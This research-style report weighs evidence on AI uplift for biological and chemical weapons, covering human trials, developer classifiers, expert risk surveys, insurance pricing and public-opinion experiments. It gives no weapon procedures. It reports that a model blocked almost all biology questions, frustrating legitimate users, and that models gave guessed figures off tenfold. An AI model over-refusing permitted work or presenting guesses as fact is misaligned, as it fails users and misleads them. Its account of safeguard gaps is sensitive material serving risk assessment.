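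Hong, Kleinman and colleagues decided in advance to judge their trial by how many people finished the three central tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Four people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

However, the AI group did better on four of the trial's five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, that gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

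After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have modestly raised the chance of success or even slightly lowered it, but it probably did not triple it.

The trial cannot show much more than that because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

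A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that many novices failed because they used the wrong combination of materials, not just because they were clumsy in the laboratory. It re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for a task that required some choices on a computer before the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for extra materials as well as the right ones, then used a wrong combination. Only 29 people had tried an approach that could have worked.

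Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, though, since the people who chose correctly could also have been the most capable in the laboratory.

### Larger gains on screen than on paper

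Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on biology problems that needed only a computer, giving some participants up to 13 hours for a task. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers' headline result was that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats that wording, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates.

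AI greatly improved novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. In one virology exercise, however, AI made no clear difference. All the participants had received the key scientific paper, so some of AI's usual advantage may come from finding the right source.

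Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a much larger trial of written plans. Gupta and colleagues report that 527 people, most of them with a little relevant education, planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using either an unreleased model or only public tools. Some wrote a plan from scratch with AI, and others used AI to revise a plan they had written without it. Amazon counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

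Only the radiological plans met that test. Amazon then added safeguards, retested the model and found that it no longer met the test. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. Yet in 19% of the biological plans that people wrote with AI, the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without making a novice's plan much better than one written with a search engine. This matters for SB 53, which refers to expert-level assistance and excludes information that people could get elsewhere, but does not require anyone to measure the difference in results.

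Anthropic tested people with more training for its April 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. It asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete laboratory procedure for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would ruin it. People using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, significantly fewer than people with only the internet. The best procedure anyone wrote still had two.

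| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 small teams | Written attack plans | No measurable difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of about 10 | Written plans, two days | Scores about 2.5 times as high |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work, eight weeks | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |
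| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | Accuracy about 17%, against 5% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 12 biologists with the new model, 6 with only the internet | Written laboratory procedure | Fewer fatal mistakes, but none free of them |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 people with little training | Written attack plans | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

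### How high scores and weak results can both be true

A model that answers most questions correctly can still leave its user far from a working weapon. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a novice has an 80% chance of completing each of the first nine but only a 5% chance of completing the tenth, which requires manual skill. The chance of completing the project is 0.8⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.7%. If AI raises the chance for each of the first nine steps to 95% and leaves the tenth unchanged, the total rises to about 3.2%. A sceptic who says the project will almost certainly fail and a proponent who says AI has made it nearly five times as likely to succeed would both be right.

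The difficult step often depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. For example, reading a description of healthy cells is a poor substitute for seeing them. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, AI users' confidence in the models fell, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

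Novices may also fail to get good advice from a model that could give it. About 40% of the AI group at Active Site never uploaded a picture to the model. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. A novice may spend a week acting on a wrong answer that an expert could recognise and follow up with a better question.

The Active Site trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only four hours a day for eight weeks and could not ask another person for help. Someone with a year and a knowledgeable friend might do much better, with or without AI.

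### Help for novices and help for experts

Very few people want to cause mass death, and most of them have no training in biology, so a tool that let anyone make a dangerous virus would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Far fewer are experts, but an expert starts much closer to success and might need only a little help.

Many people fall between these extremes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts could use it to work outside their own speciality. American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and related subjects each year, so a model that helped only people with this training would still help a great many.

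Anthropic's risk policy has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. The lower threshold is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 crossed this threshold, but treated the model as if it did. The higher threshold concerns new weapons more destructive than any known ones. In April it applied to a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. By September it applied to a model that could replace rare specialists such a project would otherwise need to recruit, which is a harder condition to meet.

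In June, before the threshold changed, Anthropic called its decision that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the threshold's April wording. Anthropic had said in April that it would probably revise the threshold, because many models already met a very literal reading of it by making scientists more productive. That is a fair reason to change it, but "did not cross the threshold" meant something different in September than in April.

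Expert tests of Mythos 5.1 gave Anthropic better evidence for its September conclusion than the wording of a rule did. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third found it nearly useless. The biologists typically thought it would save an expert meaningful time. Some of the model's numbers were guesses, including some that were off by a factor of ten. Testers who knew how to challenge the model usually caught these, while others built them into their plans.

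One exercise suggested that AI can narrow the gap between generalists and specialists. Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' proposals from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise had only five teams, and nobody tested the proposals on plants.

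*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further exercise involving Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model. But no proposal has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the higher threshold, though he doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a model that did. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to commission independent assessments and larger trials with people.

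The real misuse cases reported so far have mostly involved experts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose work "could support" weapons development. All five cases involved scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The word "could" matters because research on dangerous diseases often looks the same whether its purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. Five cases from one company also aren't enough to establish how common misuse is, and novices may be missing from them because clumsy questions are easier to stop before a case becomes serious.

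### Specialised biology models

Chat models like Claude mostly help by explaining, planning and finding mistakes. Specialised biology models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and produce new designs. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, used a biology model called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

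A novice would get little from a biological AI model, because its output is a string of genetic code that takes training to interpret, build and test. These tools mainly extend what experts could do. Epoch AI found in early 2025 that only 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. Many are small enough for a university to train and publish, so they fall far below the computing thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

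The division between the two kinds of model is becoming less clear. In April 2026 Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, nearly matched leading specialists at designing genetic sequences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes GPT-Rosalind, the company's reasoning model for the life sciences, which it offers to trusted developers working on defences against disease. If a chat model can also run the specialised tools and explain their output, people with less training will be able to use the tools.

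### What the developers' safeguards do

Most of these trials removed the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, so an ordinary user would get less help than the results suggest. The main safeguard is a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks conversations for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around its classifiers, watches for suspicious accounts and protects the model's weights from theft. In September 2026, it rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons as low but not negligible with these protections in place.

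Strict classifiers also obstruct legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic accepts that this frustrated legitimate users but argues that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August but still barred subjects such as virology and toxicology. Researchers who need more access can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, through a scheme described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

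The safeguards don't always work, or aren't always on. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The trial used models from mid-2025, and many of its questions would be innocent in another setting, so the figure doesn't show that nine in ten people could get help with a weapon today.

The other failure was organisational. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers were inactive for 11 months on exchanges with contractors. A contractor is less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous member of the public, but a company that cites its safeguards as a reason its risk is low needs to know where they are running.

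### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons don't reproduce, so an attacker has to make and spread the whole quantity needed to do harm. This limits the damage from any one attack, whereas a contagious disease could keep spreading. But making a poison requires ordinary industrial chemistry, which more people understand than virology.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars, trained scientists and its own chemical plant. It intended to make nerve gas by the tonne, but the plant leaked, injured its workers and never reached the planned output. In March 1995, fearing a police raid, members released a rushed and impure batch on the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died, about 50 suffered severe injuries, and thousands more went to hospital. Aum's attempts to make biological weapons, which began in 1990, killed nobody.

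Aum's chemists could make nerve gas in small amounts, but the group failed to produce large amounts safely or spread them effectively. An AI adviser might have caught some of the group's mistakes, but it could not have stopped a badly built plant from leaking. Although the attack fell short of the group's aims, it still caused roughly the number of casualties that SB 53 sets as its threshold for a catastrophe.

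There is less research on whether AI helps with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In Amazon's trial, AI improved already written chemical plans in operational areas, such as avoiding detection, but not in technical ones. The improvement was too small to count as material under Amazon's rule. But experts, judging plans that nobody carried out, guessed that the average chemical plan had an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, compared with 2.6% for the average biological plan.

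Specialised software can also design poisons. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, took a program that normally helps them avoid toxic drugs and set it to look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it suggested 40,000 potentially lethal molecules, including known chemical weapons. The scientists made none of them. The experiment showed that a list of poisons is now easy to produce, but Aum's chemists already knew of poisons they could use.

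### Sceptics, proponents and out-of-date trials

Sceptics take the null results as evidence that information was never the main obstacle. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past state and terrorist programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even well-funded programmes with documents and equipment struggled when they lacked experienced people working well together. On this view, an AI model mainly improves access to information, which Aum already had. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reported in September 2026 that many scientists think existing measures are sufficient.

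Proponents reply that sceptics use "tacit knowledge" to describe very different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that a person can learn routine techniques in days or weeks, while the judgement needed to solve a new problem takes years to develop. They also argue that the simplest routes to causing harm require only basic skills. The Active Site trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. But about 94% of all participants did not finish the three central tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided, so basic skills alone were not enough to complete them in eight weeks.

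Their most important reply is that trials lag behind the models. Active Site's participants stopped work in August 2025, and the results came out six months later. By the time Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis, Anthropic had released several stronger models. A null result for a model that few people still use is weak evidence about its successors, as RAND's was about the models of 2025.

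The same reply could explain away any null result, since there will always be a newer model. It is more convincing when someone identifies a specific mistake that held people back and shows that newer models avoid it, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for one task. But such evidence doesn't show how many more people would finish the practical work with better advice. Measuring that would require another laboratory trial, with several hundred participants if success remained as rare as it was in 2025.

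The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concludes that general-purpose models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions. It also reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The experts found it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials and equipment, still hold attackers back. This uncertainty is a reason for precautions, but it does not show that AI has made these weapons easy to build.

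## How probable experts judge these catastrophes to be, and what the estimates are worth

Experiments can measure how well a model breaks into a network or helps a novice grow cells, but not the probability of a disaster. The expected-loss test requires that probability and, above all, an estimate of how much a rule would lower it. Researchers can't calculate these from past AI catastrophes the way a car insurer uses past crashes, so they ask experts. The experts' answers range from 21% over five years to 0.01% by 2030, largely because the researchers asked about very different events.

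### A panel of 272 experts

The higher figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. In September 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries rated AI risks and could give their reasons. They could revise their ratings in October and again in November, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. Anonymity keeps prominent experts from swaying the group, and repetition lets people who misread a question correct their answers.

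The 24 risks included discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

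Panellists gave weapons and cyberattacks an average 21.0% probability of catastrophe without new measures (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with them. Discrimination was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity or the five that panellists most often chose as a top concern. But like every other risk on the list, it still had at least a 5% probability of catastrophe with the new measures.

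A five-year figure has to become a yearly one before it can go into the expected-loss test. If the chance *p* is the same every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, then

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 1 − 0.21

which makes *p* about 4.6%. The 12% figure becomes about 2.5% a year. A constant chance is a convenient assumption rather than a likely one, since AI is improving quickly and defences may improve too.

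The two yearly figures differ by about 2.1 percentage points, which is an expert guess at Δ*p*, the drop in yearly probability. If the catastrophe would cause a $100 billion loss, that drop would be worth $2.1 billion a year. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so each expert may have imagined a different set, and the reduction can't be attributed to any particular law.

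### What the 21% refers to

The category of weapons and cyberattacks covers everything from a government's autonomous weapons to biological and chemical weapons and a lone criminal's malware, so the 21% figure doesn't give the chance of an attack on a power grid or of an engineered epidemic. Financial crises have no category. Panellists named finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and national security, but that doesn't show how likely a financial crisis is.

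The scale also puts very different losses at the same level. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would put a million deaths at over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told panellists to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. For example, a national blackout is only "severe", the second-highest level, on the infrastructure scale, but it would be catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion. Much of the 21% may therefore come from expensive events that kill few people.

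Some of the estimated probability may reflect losses that build up over time rather than a single event. The researchers tested the survey with a financial threshold of $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. One panellist still wrote that damage from cyberattacks exceeds the catastrophic level every year, but gave that level as $20 billion, a fifth of the published figure. A panellist commenting on discrimination predicted that it would be hard to keep the cost of biased decisions below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over the five years.

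California's SB 53 sets far lower thresholds than the panel but counts only harm from a single incident. On the panel's scale, 50 deaths would be "substantial", the middle level, and a $1 billion loss would be "severe". The lower thresholds make an SB 53 catastrophe more likely than the panel's kind, but the single-incident rule makes it less likely, so the 21% could be too high or too low for the risk that the statute describes.

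In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. The survey can't show how much risk AI adds because the researchers didn't ask for a baseline without AI.

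### Who answered, and how

Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 of the 272 claimed expertise, so the 21% is the average view of at most 84 people. The confidence interval shows how far that average might move with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for any bias that such experts share.

The survey's participants may well be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the team could track, only 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to specialise in its dangers and to complete a long survey about them, though they may also know things that others don't.

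Many panellists are also among the paper's co-authors, who number 188 according to Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. One of them, Stephen Casper, had earlier argued that demands for more evidence can delay regulation indefinitely. The paper calls for "urgent, concrete action rather than further delay", so some of the people making that call also supplied the opinions used to support it. This doesn't invalidate the ratings, which panellists gave anonymously. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the results.

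The most suspicious result is that all 24 risks stayed at 5% or higher even with practical measures in place. If the risks were independent, these figures would imply at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures because the categories overlap. Even so, the list includes exposure to toxic content, and one panellist wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years.

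Averaging could explain part of this. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, their average is 5.9%, a figure none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale.

The survey's format could also have affected the estimates. Psychologists have found that when people divide probability among categories, they tend towards giving each an equal share. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20%, close to the probability the panel gave catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. That may be a coincidence, but splitting the lower end of the scale into more levels might have produced a smaller figure.

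Supporters of regulation can make a good argument from the study without trusting its exact numbers. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The agency that runs many of America's large dams, for example, considers action when the yearly chance of a failure exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Even if the panel's estimate of 4.6% a year were a hundred times too high, the true figure would be more than four times that threshold. The comparison is rough, because engineers can inspect a dam and have records of how other dams failed.

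The panel also finished in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so its members might give higher figures today. It will be hard to tell in 2030 whether they were right. People can count deaths, but they may never agree on whether a "global breakdown of truth and trust", another of the study's catastrophes, has happened.

### Forecasting much larger disasters

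The 0.01% figure comes from a forecasting tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 *superforecasters*, people unusually good at predicting political and economic events. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. Saeri and colleagues give the tournament's estimates of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2030 as 0.01% to 0.35%.

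These estimates are far below 21%, but they may not contradict it, because very large disasters are much rarer than large ones. If an event 800 times as deadly were 800 times as rare, a 21% chance of a million deaths would correspond to a 0.03% chance of 800 million deaths, which is within the tournament's range. This rule of thumb is crude and leaves out the panel's financial and intangible harms. Still, because the Delphi panel and the tournament answered different questions, the gap between their estimates doesn't show that the panel is wildly alarmist or that the tournament's forecasters are complacent.

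Participants in the tournament disagreed even though they all answered the same questions. The typical AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the typical superforecaster put it at about 2%. After months of argument, the two groups' estimates were barely closer.

Forecasters also disagreed about engineered diseases. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) analyses forecasts of a genetically engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The median biosecurity expert put the chance at 10.25%, higher than about nine in ten superforecasters did. Roughly a tenth of the superforecasters put it at zero when rounded to one decimal place, while at least two experts put it above 25%. The question covered engineered pandemics of any origin, with or without help from AI.

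Superforecasters' better general record is a reason to prefer their lower figures, but it comes from questions that resolve within a year or two and resemble earlier events. Both groups did badly on AI itself. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. The institute found little connection between participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved by then and how worried they were about extinction, so the results don't show whose long-range figures to trust.

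### An epidemic forecast overtaken by events

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about a smaller disaster, an epidemic that people cause deliberately or accidentally and that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the annual chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

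This design avoids two of the Delphi study's problems. It covers one kind of event that people could recognise if it happened, and it includes a baseline, so the difference of 1.2 percentage points is an estimate of the risk that AI adds.

The institute also asked the experts to assume compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models. Their estimate then fell to 0.4% a year, almost back to the baseline. At $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths amount to $1 trillion, so reducing the annual risk by 1.1 percentage points would be worth $11 billion a year. Some of that benefit would come from the screening, which is the kind of defence outside the AI model that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

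Most of the forecasters thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio tested this, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher figure, which was conditional on AI matching the virologists, therefore already applied.

That mistake could make their estimate of the danger too low or too high. Experts who underestimate AI may also underestimate what people will do with it. But they may have assumed that a model that good at virology could guide a novice through the practical work. They gave the 1.5% figure before the Active Site trial, in which AI did not help more novices finish the central tasks.

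| Who gave the estimate | What would happen | Period | Probability | About per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | 21.0% | 4.6% |
| Delphi panel | The same, with practical measures | Five years | 12% | 2.5% |
| 2022 tournament | AI kills about 800 million people | To 2030 | 0.01–0.35% | 0.001–0.04% |
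| Biosecurity experts, 2022 | An engineered pandemic kills over 1% of humanity | To 2100 | 10.25% | 0.14% |
| Biology and biosecurity experts, 2025 | A human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000, once AI matches top virologists | One year | 1.5% | 1.5% |

### Pricing events that have never happened

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a different way to produce estimates. They argue that AI risk is harder to estimate than a known set of events with unknown probabilities, because nobody can list all the possible events. People also tend to assume that the worst disaster they know of is the worst possible, a mistake the paper names after the Roman poet Lucretius.

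They sort disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who relies only on past events would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero. Under their proposal, one team would write detailed scenarios to move more disasters from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Insurance underwriters, who price risks, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Officials would combine the results, and the process would start again.

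The simplest version of the mathematics is a standard insurance model. Let *N* be the number of disasters in a period and *Z* the loss from each. The total loss is

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* = *N*

Suppose underwriters expect one AI-assisted attack on a grid every 50 years, with an average loss of $40 billion. The expected loss is then $800 million a year. If losses also follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption, about 8% of attacks would cost more than $100 billion, so the chance of an attack that large is roughly 0.16% a year. All these inputs are invented, but writing them down lets a critic say which one is wrong.

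The authors model this on an exercise that American insurers already carry out. In 2024 the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which the US Treasury runs, asked insurers to estimate what they would have lost in a kind of attack that had never happened, a car bomb scattering radioactive material from a street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning in September 2023. The instructions gave the wind direction and the districts the material would contaminate, and insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical claims.

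However, the Atlanta exercise covers only how much insurers would lose, not how likely the attack is. It is a good precedent for estimating damage, but probability is harder to estimate. An underwriter pricing an AI-assisted blackout scenario has no record of claims to consult and may know less about AI than the person who wrote the scenario.

Detailed stories can also mislead. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the early 1980s that people judged a flood caused by a Californian earthquake more likely than a flood anywhere in North America from any cause, which it cannot be. Carpenter and colleagues want rich scenarios because the detail shows where someone could intervene, and they think structured stories will expose implausible fears. They also want the scenario writers and the underwriters to work independently. That should help, but vivid stories could still mislead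 the underwriters who read them.

An insurer that sells policies has another reason to be careful, because it loses money if its price is too low and customers if it is too high. Underwriters in the proposed scheme might not sell any cover, in which case they would lack this incentive.

### What insurers do in practice

Insurers cover rare events. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, deal with risks with little or no historical data, according to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). The greater difficulty is that many customers might claim at once. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) identified this problem in catastrophic cyber risk, since one attack can cross borders and hit many insured companies in several industries.

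Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses come from unrelated fires, the insurer will pay about $100 million almost every year and can set its prices accordingly. If they come from a single software flaw that would hit every customer at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which could bankrupt it.

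Insurers therefore limit or exclude risks they can't spread. Since March 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. Terrorism cover in the United States depends on the government's promise to pay most of the insured losses from a very large attack.

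Such exclusions show only that insurers can't price or bear a loss at a premium customers would pay. They don't prove that the market considers AI too dangerous, as supporters of regulation sometimes claim. An insurer might exclude even an event it considers extremely unlikely, because one occurrence would ruin it. But the exclusions do mean that victims and taxpayers would bear much of the cost of a catastrophe, which supports the argument that developers would not pay for all the harm they cause.

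### Three meanings of "speculative"

Critics who call a scenario speculative may mean that it has never happened, that nobody agrees how it would happen, or that nobody can put a reliable number on it. Each objection needs its own answer. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of extinction and collapse, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly divide each route to disaster into steps, such as the first failure, its spread and the failure of attempts to stop it. They argue that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest, and they give no overall probability. Separating the steps this way is also useful for assessing smaller disasters.

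An AI-assisted blackout is speculative mainly because it has never happened. The attacks in Ukraine showed that cyberattacks can cut power, but there is no evidence that AI could coordinate enough of them at once to cause a blackout on the scale of GovAI's scenario. Any probability for an attack that large is a guess. A smaller attack would need less coordination, so estimating its probability would take less guesswork.

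Experts disagree about whether good advice can replace practical experience in making biological weapons, and the laboratory evidence comes from old AI models. This scenario has the most carefully constructed forecast, but the forecasters were wrong by years about when the ability their estimate depended on would arrive. The chemical scenario is less speculative in one respect, because Aum Shinrikyo killed people with nerve gas in 1995, but there is no public case of AI helping anyone do the same.

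The strength of the case for an AI-driven financial crisis depends on the scenario. There is agreement on how an attack on one large bank could cause a systemic crisis, but no such attack has caused one. A crash in which AI traders at many firms all sell at once is more speculative. Automated selling has crashed markets before, but nobody has shown that language models would turn such a crash into a banking crisis, and neither the Delphi panel nor the tournament produced a probability for one.

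## Does concern about catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms?

Some critics think that talking about catastrophe does harm in itself, so even a reliable forecast of one would not satisfy them. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

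Critics who say that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms are making several claims, which need different evidence. News about extinction might make the public worry less about deepfakes and biased software. Legislators might neglect bills on present harms, and funders might neglect research on them. Or a law against catastrophe might pass in place of a law against present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into premises and questions whether talk of extinction causes each effect. For example, some critics blame such talk for AI hype and investment, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction.

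### What the public worries about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether concern about catastrophe crowds out the public's concern about present harms. Its three survey experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, another about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics.

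Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Participants in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. Participants in the third rated capability, likelihood and seriousness.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them even rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

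One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its margin of error, calculated from the published P-value, makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

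The experiments are a limited test of whether concern about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Participants read a few headlines once, rather than following the news for years. They could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas an editor with one space on the front page has to choose. And the headlines were about threats to humanity's existence, so the results apply only indirectly to blackouts or bank failures.

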